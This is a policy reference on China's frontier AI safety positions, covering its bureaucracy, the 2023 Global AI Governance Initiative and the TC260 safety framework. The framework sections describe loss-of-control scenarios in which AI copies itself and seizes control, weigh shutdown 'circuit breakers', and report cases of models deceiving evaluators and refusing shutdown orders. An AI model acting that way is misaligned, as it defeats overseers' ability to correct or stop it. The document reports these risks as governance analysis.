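# China's Official Positions on Frontier AI Safety and Global AI Governance

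## Who speaks for China on AI, and which documents bind

Since 2023 the Chinese government and the ruling Communist Party have issued texts on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and how the world should govern it. Some are diplomatic proposals to other countries, some are guidance for engineers, and some are regulations that Chinese companies must obey. Several address frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In July 2026 China also founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai with 29 founding member countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

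People outside China disagree about whether Beijing is open to binding limits on frontier AI or whether its texts mainly improve its standing abroad while requiring little of it. Much depends on who wrote a given text and whether anyone has to obey it. Chinese documents that look alike in English translation can differ greatly in both respects.

### Party, cabinet and agencies

Two parallel hierarchies, the state and the Communist Party, run China. The state has a legislature (the National People's Congress), a cabinet (the State Council) and ministries. The Party has a Central Committee of a few hundred members and a Politburo of about two dozen, which Xi Jinping heads as general secretary. In his 2026 guide to the bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Matt Sheehan writes that real political power lies with the Party, which works either through direct reporting chains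 or through Party committees inside state bodies.

The Central Committee adopts broad policy decisions at its plenums, and its July 2024 decision included the goal of establishing an AI safety supervision system. The Politburo occasionally holds study sessions on AI, at which experts lecture and Xi sets the Party's position. State media publish a summary but no transcript.

The State Council issues the large development plans, such as the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and the "AI+" initiative of 2025 for spreading AI through the economy. It leaves nearly all regulation to the bodies directly below it. The main one is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI. CAC is both a government agency and the office of a Party commission, which Xi used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. Government documents sometimes use CAC's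 Party name. The byline of MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), issued by eight bodies, lists it as the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. TC260, the national technical committee on cybersecurity standards, works under CAC and drafts many of China's AI standards. In March 2026 it set up a working group solely for AI safety, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

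Several other ministries help make AI policy. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planner, has coordinated AI policy across ministries since ChatGPT appeared, though the government never announced this role and Sheehan could not establish how it works. The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on where the science is going. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial uses and does much of the technical work behind CAC's rules. The Foreign Ministry's arms control department runs AI diplomacy.

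This division of labor matters when interpreting Chinese promises. Foreign officials mostly meet the Foreign Ministry, while the people who could write limits on frontier models work at CAC. CAC focuses on domestic affairs and ideology and, as far as Sheehan knows, has little experience of technical talks with foreign governments.

### What each kind of document can do

The National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets out which bodies may make binding rules and which rules prevail in a conflict. It does not cover Politburo summaries or diplomatic initiatives. The table lists the main types of document from most to least formal.

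| Document | Issuer | Example in AI | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | No general AI law; scholars have published drafts | Prevails over everything except the constitution |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Network Data Security Management Regulations (2024) | Binding; ranks below laws |
| Departmental rule | CAC and ministries, often jointly | Interim Measures on generative AI services (2023) | Binding, within limits that higher law sets |
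| Mandatory national standard | State Council, or a body it authorizes | Labeling of AI-generated content (2025) | Binding |
| Recommended standard | State standards authorities | Many testing and security standards | Voluntary on its face |
| Plan or "opinions" | State Council or ministries | "AI+" initiative (2025) | Steers officials; few direct duties for firms |
| Technical framework | TC260 | AI Safety Governance Framework | None of its own |
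| Diplomatic initiative | Foreign Ministry or top leaders | Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | None; a statement of position |
| Politburo summary | The Party, through state media | Study session of April 2025 | No legal force, great political weight |

Most binding Chinese AI rules are departmental rules. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a department may not reduce citizens' or organizations' rights or add to their obligations without grounds in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. Read literally, this means CAC could not cap the training of frontier models entirely on its own authority. But the legal grounds can be broad. The 2023 measures on generative AI, for example, are based on general statutes about cybersecurity and data. The State Council can also annul any departmental rule it finds inappropriate. Only a law can create crimes, so a limit that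 carried prison terms would have to go through the legislature.

Under the *Standardization Law*, companies must follow mandatory standards, while the state only encourages them to adopt recommended ones (*Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017), translated by SESEC, a European standards project). In practice, however, CAC requires companies to register and test models before release, and it attaches technical standards that specify the tests, so a nominally voluntary standard can decide whether a product reaches the market.

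A document may also lose content as it becomes more authoritative. An early draft of TC260's security requirements for generative AI, a technical document of early 2024, mentioned long-term risks such as deception by AI systems and help with biological weapons. The first draft of the more authoritative national standard based on that document did not mention such risks. Quoting only the early draft would therefore show what its drafters worried about but misstate the rule.

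Politburo summaries are not enforceable in court, but Article 3 of the Legislation Law puts all lawmaking under Party leadership, and lower-level officials borrow the summaries' wording. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* gives an example. The state plan for 2026–2030 promotes risk management across the whole life of an AI system, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response, in language that closely mirrors Xi's remarks at the April 2025 study session. A summary may therefore be a better guide to next year's regulation than the binding rules, but it does not establish what a company must do today. Diplomatic initiatives have neither legal force nor this influence on regulation, although TC260's drafters described the first version of their framework as a way of implementing one.

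### China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023, chiefly to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI Action Summit. The summit's official list of side events called it "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute", according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*

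China created the association partly to get invited to the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, which the Biden administration was preparing in 2024. According to Sheehan, foreign contacts told the Chinese side that it would need its own institute even to be considered. Chinese experts who cared about safety then pressed the government to create one, parts of the bureaucracy competed for control of it, and the government settled on an association of existing organizations.

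The association's eight founding members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two research bodies under MIIT, the China Center for Information Industry Development and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The Center for Information Industry Development has little background in AI, and *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) suggests that it may be there to provide support services or to speak for industrial development. Tsinghua is the central member, and the association uses its telephone number and address.

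CnAISDA talks to foreigners and advises the government. Singer and colleagues found few signs that it would test models itself, though CAICT and the Shanghai and Beijing laboratories run their own evaluations, of uneven or unclear quality. CnAISDA's legal status is unclear. Sheehan describes it as formally outside the government but, from what he and others were told, under the NDRC. The Asia Society's 2026 paper *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists it among many Chinese bodies with a stake in frontier AI and concludes that Beijing still lacks a clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risks. The paper also finds that Washington has no single institution in charge of model evaluation or release decisions.

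Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted in 2025 that the new world organization in Shanghai would push CnAISDA aside. That had not happened by July 2026, when CnAISDA ran a closed workshop on frontier AI evaluation for more than 70 participants, including embassy officials and delegates from Britain and the United States. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), an account by one of the hosts, still describes CnAISDA as "representing China" in exchanges with safety institutes abroad. Nobody has shown that this role includes the power to commit the government to anything or to make a Chinese developer submit a model.

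### Experts who are close to the state

People associated with CnAISDA have given far stronger warnings about AI risk than the government has. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, warned a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humans would be eliminated if they did nothing about the "new species" they were creating. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 statement that placed extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Such remarks are the scholars' own views, not government positions, even when a scholar sits on a government committee and speaks at an official conference.

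A document's venue or wording does not reliably show who wrote it. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led a report that was released at the World Internet Conference, which CAC organizes. About 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed to the report, and the text is theirs, not CAC's. According to AI Safety in China's summary, it warns of risks to "even human survival". In April 2026 sixteen scientific societies issued a governance initiative whose title and vocabulary closely resemble those of a government one. Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* identifies the societies as affiliates of the China Association for Science and Technology, a body with close ties to the state. Both AI laws listed in zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an online index of some 40 documents, are scholars' proposals.

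These experts are neither independent in the Western sense nor irrelevant. University presidents are generally Party officials, and research priorities follow national ones. Academics are also among the main channels by which policy ideas reach the leadership, and Singer and colleagues suggest that a 2025 speech by Xi may show the influence of the CnAISDA circle. An expert's warning is therefore fair evidence of what the leadership is hearing, but it is evidence of what the leadership has accepted only if the idea also appears in a document from one of the bodies above.

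### Two words that carry several meanings

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", and translators render it differently. For the 2024 TC260 document on generative AI, the translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, uses "safety", while the zh-ai-community index uses "security". ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, a translation of a similar text, uses both, separated by a slash. The choice matters because the word covers such a wide range of risks. CSET counted more than 30 in the TC260 document alone, ranging from algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data to answers about China's political system.

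Observers disagree about whether *anquan* has begun to include the risks that worry Western safety researchers. Sheehan has argued that it has. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that China cares about the same safety risks as his side does. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urges caution and cites a pledge on AI *anquan* that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other companies signed in December 2024 as an example of "imagined convergence". The word alone cannot settle the dispute, because every party can find texts that use it in the sense that supports their argument.

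"Controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) is more ambiguous. In July 2026 Xi promised, in China Economic Review's paraphrase, that China would improve its laws, standards and ethical guidelines "to ensure AI remains safe, reliable and controllable". Hong Yanqing, a professor of cybersecurity law whom China Daily quoted on TC260's framework, used the same three adjectives to mean that humanity must keep AI from escaping control and threatening human survival. If Xi meant the same, he was promising laws against loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction in ways people cannot correct.

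Xi's sentence fits other programs just as well, because "controllable" has several meanings. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes how the 2023 measures require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites subversion of state power, so the word could mean compliant with censorship. In network security, it could mean that outsiders cannot hijack the model. In industrial policy, it usually appears in the compound *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "self-reliant and controllable", which describes chips and software that no foreign government can cut off, so the sentence could also be about supply chains.

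These meanings can hold at once. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a fear that AI could escape human "and therefore the party's" control, and the Party may well see losing human control and losing its own control as one problem. That gives Beijing its own reason to worry about runaway systems. It also means that a foreign negotiator can learn almost nothing from a general promise of controllable AI until a text specifies a risk and a measure against it.

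### Four tests of a binding limit

In this reference, a "binding limit" is a rule that names an AI activity or capability, sets a threshold, provides a way to check compliance, and attaches a consequence to a breach. The term is not a category in Chinese law.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows how the four tests apply between states. The activity is a nuclear explosion, and the threshold is zero. A worldwide network of seismic and other monitoring stations provides verification, with on-site inspections to follow once the treaty is in force. The consequence is the weakest part: members can suspend a violator's rights, recommend collective measures or take the case to the United Nations. The treaty passes all four tests on paper but is not in force, because it needs ratification by 44 listed states, several of which, including China, have signed but not ratified it. Whether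 a limit binds therefore also depends on who has accepted it.

Inside China, mandatory product standards are more clearly binding. Article 25 of the Standardization Law forbids companies to make, sell, import or supply goods and services that fall short of them. Each standard's technical figure sets the threshold, and government departments inspect for compliance. Violators face civil liability, administrative penalties, a mark on their credit record and, in serious cases, prosecution. A limit on frontier models could therefore take the form of a mandatory standard under existing law. Article 10 reserves these standards for matters such as health, the safety of life and property, and national security, which would easily cover catastrophic AI risk.

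This test covers only published rules, but Chinese regulators also steer companies by private instruction, a practice known as window guidance. A telephone call from CAC could hold back a model without leaving any text to assess. Such a call could not reassure a foreign government, which would have no way to know about it.

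## The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure program. His keynote, *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development* (2023), had two sentences on AI, under the fifth of eight steps for Belt and Road cooperation. A separate text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), contains the initiative's 11 proposals. On 23 October China's UN ambassador sent this text to the Secretary-General with a cover note, and both were circulated as a General Assembly document, China's UN mission's *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). Any member state can have a text circulated this way, and circulation does not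 mean that other members agree with it.

The day before the speech, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls on advanced chips that it first imposed in October 2022. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the new rules added a "performance density" threshold to prevent workarounds. They also required a license for sales to any company headquartered in China or its subsidiaries anywhere, and put 13 Chinese entities on a trade blacklist. Xi told the forum that China stood against "unilateral sanctions, economic coercion and decoupling".

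Britain was about to host the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. China had accepted an invitation, but as late as 30 October Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) called China's attendance uncertain, partly because of the new chip rules.

### Sovereignty, blocs and barriers

Under the second proposal, countries should "respect other countries' national sovereignty and strictly abide by their laws" when they supply AI products and services. The proposal also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' "social systems and social order". A state that accepted the clause on laws would have to make its AI exporters obey the buyer's law, including its censorship law. An American chatbot offered in China would have to follow Chinese content rules.

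The Chinese text of the Initiative is stronger than the English. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023) gives both versions, and only the Chinese says that suppliers should also accept the legal jurisdiction of the countries they supply. The Chinese also objects to exploiting an *advantage* in AI technology for manipulation, which directs the objection at whichever country is ahead.

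The fourth proposal relates most closely to the chip dispute. It gives all countries, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system", equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct others, as well as barriers and supply chain disruption through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". Chatham House described the passage on barriers as "seemingly in a nod to the US efforts". This clause would require a larger concession from a particular government than any other, since the United States could hardly accept it and keep its chip rules.

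The Chinese text is narrower than the English here. It opposes *maliciously* (恶意) obstructing other countries' AI and *maliciously* cutting the supply chain, while the English omits the adverb both times. The adverb leaves room for a government to defend restrictions it can justify on other grounds. That was useful to China, which in August 2023 had begun requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips.

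The fourth proposal matters for any later limit on frontier AI because withholding chips is one of the few ways to enforce a cap on training from outside a country, and a state that took the proposal literally would have to oppose withholding them. The proposal also calls for making AI technologies available "under open-source terms", though the Chinese text only "encourages" this. Nobody can recall a model's parameters once a developer has published them, so the call for openness is in tension with the fifth proposal's demand that AI always stay under human control.

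### What the safety clauses ask for

The proposals on risk are spread through the text. The table gives the operative words of each proposal and what it would require of a state that accepted it.

| Subject | Operative words | What a state would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | "promote the establishment of" a testing and assessment system based on risk levels | Support the creation of such a system; it need not test any given model |
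| Regulation by risk | "carry out tiered and category-based management" | Sort AI into tiers of its own choosing and regulate them differently |
| Human control | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | Expect this of its developers, to whom the clause is addressed |
| Terrorist and criminal misuse | "work together to prevent and fight" | Cooperate with other states, in no specified way |
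| Military AI | "adopt a prudent and responsible attitude" | Nothing that an outsider could observe |
| Privacy and data | "gradually establish and improve" laws | Legislate at its own pace |
| Discrimination | "avoid" bias in data, design and use | Discourage it; no measure of bias |
| Ethics | "establish and improve" norms and accountability | Set up some form of ethics review |
| Safety technology | "actively develop and apply" | Encourage work on tools for governing AI |

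Nearly all of these come after "should". The English text uses "must" only once, for "developing AI for good", where the Chinese text uses 应, the same ordinary word for "should" as in the proposals before and after it.

The clauses on testing and human control come closest to setting a binding limit. The testing clause refers to risk levels without defining them, and it does not specify which systems need a test, who would run it or what would happen to a model that failed. The word "always" in the human-control clause works somewhat like a threshold because it allows no exceptions, but the text does not define control. A developer could claim to comply because its engineers can switch a system off, while a critic could dispute this because the engineers cannot predict what the system will do. The same sentence calls for AI that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced", which would help inspectors,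 but no clause provides for inspection or sets consequences for a breach.

The Initiative therefore fails at least three of the four tests. It also does not single out frontier models or large training runs. Its strongest references to the gravest dangers are the phrase "unpredictable risks" and the remark that governing AI "bears on the future of humanity". Although a diplomatic initiative does not bind other states, China could have proposed a threshold for them to accept.

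Chinese officials also gave the human-control clause varying weight. The ministry's launch-day summary, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), included testing by risk level among the "core components" but not human control. Zheng Zeguang, the ambassador in London, also left it out when he explained all 11 proposals in *The Times*, in an article that the ministry posted as *Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang Publishes an Article* (2023). He grouped four proposals under development, three under security and four under governance, and put the one on terrorists and military AI under development. However, RTHK's report on Vice Minister of Science and Technology Wu Zhaohui's speech at Bletchley Park put human control in its headline, *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023).

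### Developing countries and an institution under the UN

In the Initiative's last proposal, China calls for more "representation and voice" for developing countries and for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules". It also calls for help in closing the gaps in AI and in the capacity to govern it, but does not specify how much help or from whom. The Belt and Road Forum was a natural place for this appeal, since Xi counted more than 150 countries that had signed Belt and Road cooperation documents, whereas RTHK put the number of countries at Bletchley at a little over 25. According to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), the Chinese delegation also promoted the Initiative at Bletchley and urged more representation for developing countries.

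In the same proposal, China commits to "support discussions within the United Nations framework" on setting up a world body for AI, which is a weaker commitment than supporting the body itself. The body would "coordinate efforts" on major issues of development, security and governance, with no mention of inspecting laboratories or licensing models.

The ninth proposal would restrict such a body further. It asks for "consensus-based decision-making", a "gradual approach" and "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". Requiring consensus would let any member, including China, block a rule it dislikes. Still, the clause put Beijing on record as saying that AI needs an international governing institution, when other governments were mostly discussing summits and voluntary codes.

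### Later documents that build on it

Although the Initiative was vague, Chinese officials could cite it as authority, and they first did so within weeks. SESEC reported that Gao Lin, who headed CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, proposed using it as a guiding framework for writing standards at a standards conference on 1–4 November 2023. He also wanted officials to promote it at major events and make it a key part of international exchanges.

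The Initiative's diplomatic language about risk levels led to technical work within China. In September 2024, TC260, the standards committee under CAC, produced its *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*. The framework's second sentence reuses the Initiative's phrases "people-centered approach" and "AI for good" and states that the framework's purpose is to implement the Initiative. According to LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework*, Gao said that the framework had refined the Initiative's ideas of tiered classification, agile governance and shared governance. When the second version came out in September 2025, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), a report in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, still described the first as "closely tied" to the Initiative.

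Abroad, officials mostly built on the proposals about development. In his keynote speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi (2026) listed what China had done "since I proposed" the Initiative, naming a UN General Assembly resolution and an action plan on capacity-building, a scheme for international cooperation on applying AI, and the founding of WAICO. None of the four is mainly about testing or human control. Xi also repeated that AI must always be under human control, and the conference's closing document, Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), reuses the Initiative's wording on agile governance, tiered management and human control almost unchanged. Nearly three years after the Initiative, neither text includes a method for checking that a system is under human control.

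UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke at the same opening ceremony, the day after WAICO's founding members signed its agreement. In his remarks, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity must be shaped by all humanity* (2026), he called the Initiative "a very strong message of Chinese commitment and leadership" and described WAICO as "its natural development". China had sought this kind of endorsement since it sent the Initiative's text to his office in 2023. But Guterres was being courteous to his hosts, and he did not mention that the Initiative referred to an institution within the UN framework, while WAICO rests on a separate agreement among its members. He also asked for common approaches to testing, risk assessment and responsibility, a request that Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) omitted when it quoted the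 "natural development" remark.

### Was it an answer to export controls?

One interpretation is that the Initiative was chiefly a reply to Washington. Xi announced it one day after the United States issued new chip rules, in a speech that attacked sanctions and decoupling, and the Initiative's most pointed clause describes the American measures without naming them. On this view, the safety proposals make a complaint about trade look like a program for governing AI.

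The one-day gap between the October 2023 rules and the Initiative is weak evidence that the rules prompted it. Officials are unlikely to have drafted and cleared 11 proposals overnight, and Beijing's grievance was not new, since the rules updated controls that had been in force for a year. In February 2023, the Chinese government's *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* had already called for international mechanisms, standards and norms on AI security with broad participation. The Chinese text of the Global AI Governance Initiative opens its appeal to other countries with "we reiterate" (我们重申), where the English text has "we call on".

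The human-control clause is even older. A committee of experts under the Ministry of Science and Technology used the same Chinese wording in its ethical norms for AI in September 2021, a year before the first US chip controls. Beijing therefore did not invent the clause in response to Washington, whatever its aims for the Initiative as a whole.

Defenders of the Initiative claim that China committed itself to human control and risk testing before most other governments did. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, presents the text as China's answer to future AI risks and stresses its call for testing in *人工智能安全合作应超越地缘政治干扰* ("Cooperation on AI Safety Should Rise Above Geopolitical Interference"). The dates support the claim for the autumn of 2023. The Initiative came 12 days before President Biden's executive order on AI and the G7's code of conduct for developers,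 both of 30 October, and two weeks before the Bletchley Declaration. It also preceded the American AI safety institute, which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced on 1 November, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Global Summit Calls for Working Together for AI Safety* (2023).

The claim fails over a longer period. In 2019, more than 40 governments adopted the OECD's AI principles, which called for safeguards that preserve human judgment. In April 2021, the European Commission proposed a law that sorted AI systems by risk and required human oversight of the high-risk ones, although the EU did not adopt it until 2024. Britain had also announced in June 2023 that it would host its summit, so Beijing knew a Western-led statement on AI safety was coming and had a reason to publish first.

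The Initiative's 12-day lead over Biden's order also matters little, because the order asked for more. Until Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, the order required companies to report their safety-test results to the government for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Initiative contains neither a numerical threshold nor a duty to report.

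## The TC260 AI Safety Governance Framework

The Global AI Governance Initiative called for testing by risk level but did not define the levels. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee under CAC, set out to list the risks, grade them and propose what engineers should do about each. It released the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, the second on 15 September 2025 and the third on 14 September 2026, each time during China's annual cybersecurity awareness week.

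The framework discusses the dangers of advanced AI in much more detail than the Initiative does, with passages on weapons of mass destruction, self-replicating systems and models that criminals can retrain. It has no legal force. CAC's announcement of version 2.0, which Geopolitechs translated, calls it a "technical document" of the committee, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it among voluntary guidance. Chinese regulators often turn such guidance into standards, so a limit on frontier AI might well appear in the framework first.

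### Drafters and structure

TC260 gathered input from across the Chinese AI sector for version 1.0. Version 2.0 was drafted through the national computer emergency response center (CNCERT/CC), a body under CAC that handles cyber incidents. Sheehan and Singer found that the acknowledgments included the country's most influential government-linked technical organizations, leading laboratories and universities, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Alibaba publishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, so at least one contributor had a direct interest in how the framework treated such models.

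Both versions of the framework have four main parts: risks, technical countermeasures, "comprehensive governance measures" for government and society, and safety guidelines. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) groups the guidelines by audience, with separate guidance for developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the 2025 version groups them by stage in a system's life, from research to everyday use. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures in the 2025 guidelines, including checking outside tools for vulnerabilities before deployment and keeping logs during operation.

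Version 1.0 lists 26 risks, 13 of them "inherent" in the technology and 13 arising from its application. Version 2.0 lists nearly 30 and adds a category of "derivative" risks, which large-scale use of AI creates for society and the environment.

| Category | Where the risk arises | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | Unexplainable outputs, bias, hallucination, theft of model parameters |
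| Inherent | Data | Illegal collection, poisoned training data, leaks |
| Inherent | AI systems | Backdoors, attacks on computing infrastructure, foreign export restrictions |
| Application | Cyberspace | Harmful content, fakes that defeat identity checks, cyberattacks, flaws passed on by reused models |
| Application | The physical world | Failures in energy, finance or transport, help for criminals, knowledge of weapons |
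| Application | Public opinion ("cognitive" risks) | Information cocoons, cognitive warfare |
| Application (version 1.0) | Ethics | Discrimination, upheaval in the social order, loss of human control |
| Derivative (added in 2.0) | Society and environment | Falling demand for labor, strain on electricity, land and water, emotional dependence on chatbots, loss of human control |

The list is so broad that it is hard to tell which risks matter most to the drafters. In 2024, for example, TC260 wrote that "certain countries" might use "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the AI supply chain. It classified this complaint about American chip export restrictions as a safety risk inherent in AI, one page before the passage on cyberattacks. Sheehan and Singer note that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they expect this to continue whatever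 else the framework covers.

### Pairing risks with countermeasures

Version 1.0 ends with a table that matches every risk to one or more numbered countermeasures and to a governance measure, so developers, operators and ministries can each find their own task. For the risk that nobody can explain a model's output, for example, the table lists a paragraph telling developers to improve explainability and a governance measure on organizing and conducting research in the field.

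The match is much looser for other risks. Version 1.0 lists the risk that faulty AI decisions will cause harm in finance, energy, medicine or self-driving cars. The table's only technical countermeasure for this risk is a paragraph on tracing the end use of AI systems to prevent the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction, which would not prevent such harm. This may be a numbering error, since the preceding paragraph, on keeping a system within its preset scope, fits better. Nearly every countermeasure is also worded as a "should", with no quantity, deadline or named official, so later standards have to supply the details.

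### Knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

In 2024 TC260 treated weapons as a problem of misuse, writing that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The 2025 drafters traced the problem to training. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes their explanation that developers often train models on broad datasets which may include foundational knowledge about such weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up outside documents while it composes an answer. The drafters wrote that extremists or terrorists could exploit both this knowledge and the retrieval, and undermine "existing control regimes". Sheehan and Singer call the passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern training inevitably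 takes in dual-use knowledge, which has both civilian and military uses.

Both versions list, in nearly the same words, the countermeasure that developers should select training data strictly enough to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. To follow this fully, a developer would have to search its whole training corpus before each run, decide which documents count as sensitive, delete them and keep a record in case anyone later asked.

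Version 1.0 does not define "sensitive", which makes the term hard to apply. Instructions for making a nerve agent clearly qualify. An organic chemistry textbook or a paper on how a virus enters human cells is harder to classify, and a developer who deleted all such material would have a model of little use to chemists or doctors. Yet the drafters themselves point to this kind of foundational material as part of the danger.

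Filtering weapons documents out of the training data also does not stop a model from reading and explaining one that a search tool or a user supplies. Preventing that requires limits on what the system may look up or answer.

Version 1.0 has two further measures for weapons. Providers should cut features that users might abuse and improve at tracing what customers do with a system. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do both because it sees users' requests, but one that publishes the model's parameters cannot see how the model is used after download. The 2024 table lists the rule on excluding weapons data under poisoned training data and data leaks, while its entry for the weapons risk lists only the two measures on features and end use. A developer who looked up only the weapons entry would miss the rule on training data, which is the only instruction that applies before the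 model exists.

### Loss of control, circuit breakers and "one-click control"

In the 2024 framework, TC260 listed loss of control last among 26 risks, under ethics. It described a future AI that independently acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from humans. The technical countermeasure was modest by comparison. TC260 recommended efficient emergency controls for AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, which would not have covered a laboratory training a powerful model not yet used in those sectors.

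The 2025 version of the framework gives more weight to the risk of losing control of AI. It adds a governing principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI. The first of these, human control, holds that people should keep final decision-making authority at critical stages of a system. The framework also states that sudden "leaps" in intelligence cannot be ruled out, after which AI might compete with humanity for control.

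Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, described the change as a "major leap" in a commentary on CAC's own website. He wrote that the aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control, and that the framework's protections extend to the long-term survival of humanity. CAC's decision to publish the commentary suggests that the regulator did not object to this reading, but the commentary does not commit anyone other than Wang to it.

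The framework proposes "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for "extreme situations". A circuit breaker, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges, would shut an AI system down automatically when a measured signal passed a set limit. One-click control would let a person stop the system with a single command. To install these controls, a developer would have to choose the signals, monitor them around the clock, keep the switch where the system cannot alter it, and decide in advance who may use it when thousands of customers depend on the service.

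"Extreme situations" is too vague to serve as a trigger, and Chinese experts have not agreed on a definition of loss of control that could supply a better one. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, found no agreed definition in Chinese writing on AI. It describes two dimensions of the term's ordinary meaning: a system may stop following set rules or human wishes, or people may lose the ability to operate and manage it. An AI agent that deletes files against instructions, but that its engineers can still shut down, is out of control only in the first sense. A circuit breaker for that case would monitor the agent's behavior. A circuit breaker for the second case would have to act before the engineers lost access, based on signs that nobody has yet specified.

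A switch also wouldn't help much in the drafters' own scenario of self-replication, because a copy on a rented server abroad would keep running after the developer pressed the button. TC260 seems to have become more aware of the problem since. In version 3.0, the drafters discuss cases of models that deceived their evaluators and refused orders to shut down, according to a Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* ("China's Chilling AI Risk Warning").

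### Flaws and misuse spreading from open-weight models

Version 1.0 deals only with the reuse of models. Many companies build products by fine-tuning a foundation model, which means training a large general-purpose model further for their own purpose, and a security flaw in the original passes to everything built on it. TC260's countermeasures were to protect running models from tampering and to keep their outputs within the law on personal and important data, but neither would reveal an inherited flaw.

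By September 2025 Chinese developers had released many capable open-weight models, which the drafters named as one of the breakthroughs "beyond expectation" that required a new version. Sheehan and Singer consider version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. Besides the problem of inherited flaws, the drafters now also warned that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'".

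The countermeasure is a single sentence calling for stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer find it unsatisfying. Read literally, it would require someone to test a base model and then a sample of its descendants for the same defects, which would help find backdoors. But a criminal who retrains a model to write malware is not exploiting a defect, so an assessment of flaws would miss this risk. Addressing that risk would require a decision before release, for example by testing how easily an outsider can remove the safeguards, then delaying or refusing release if they are too easy to remove.

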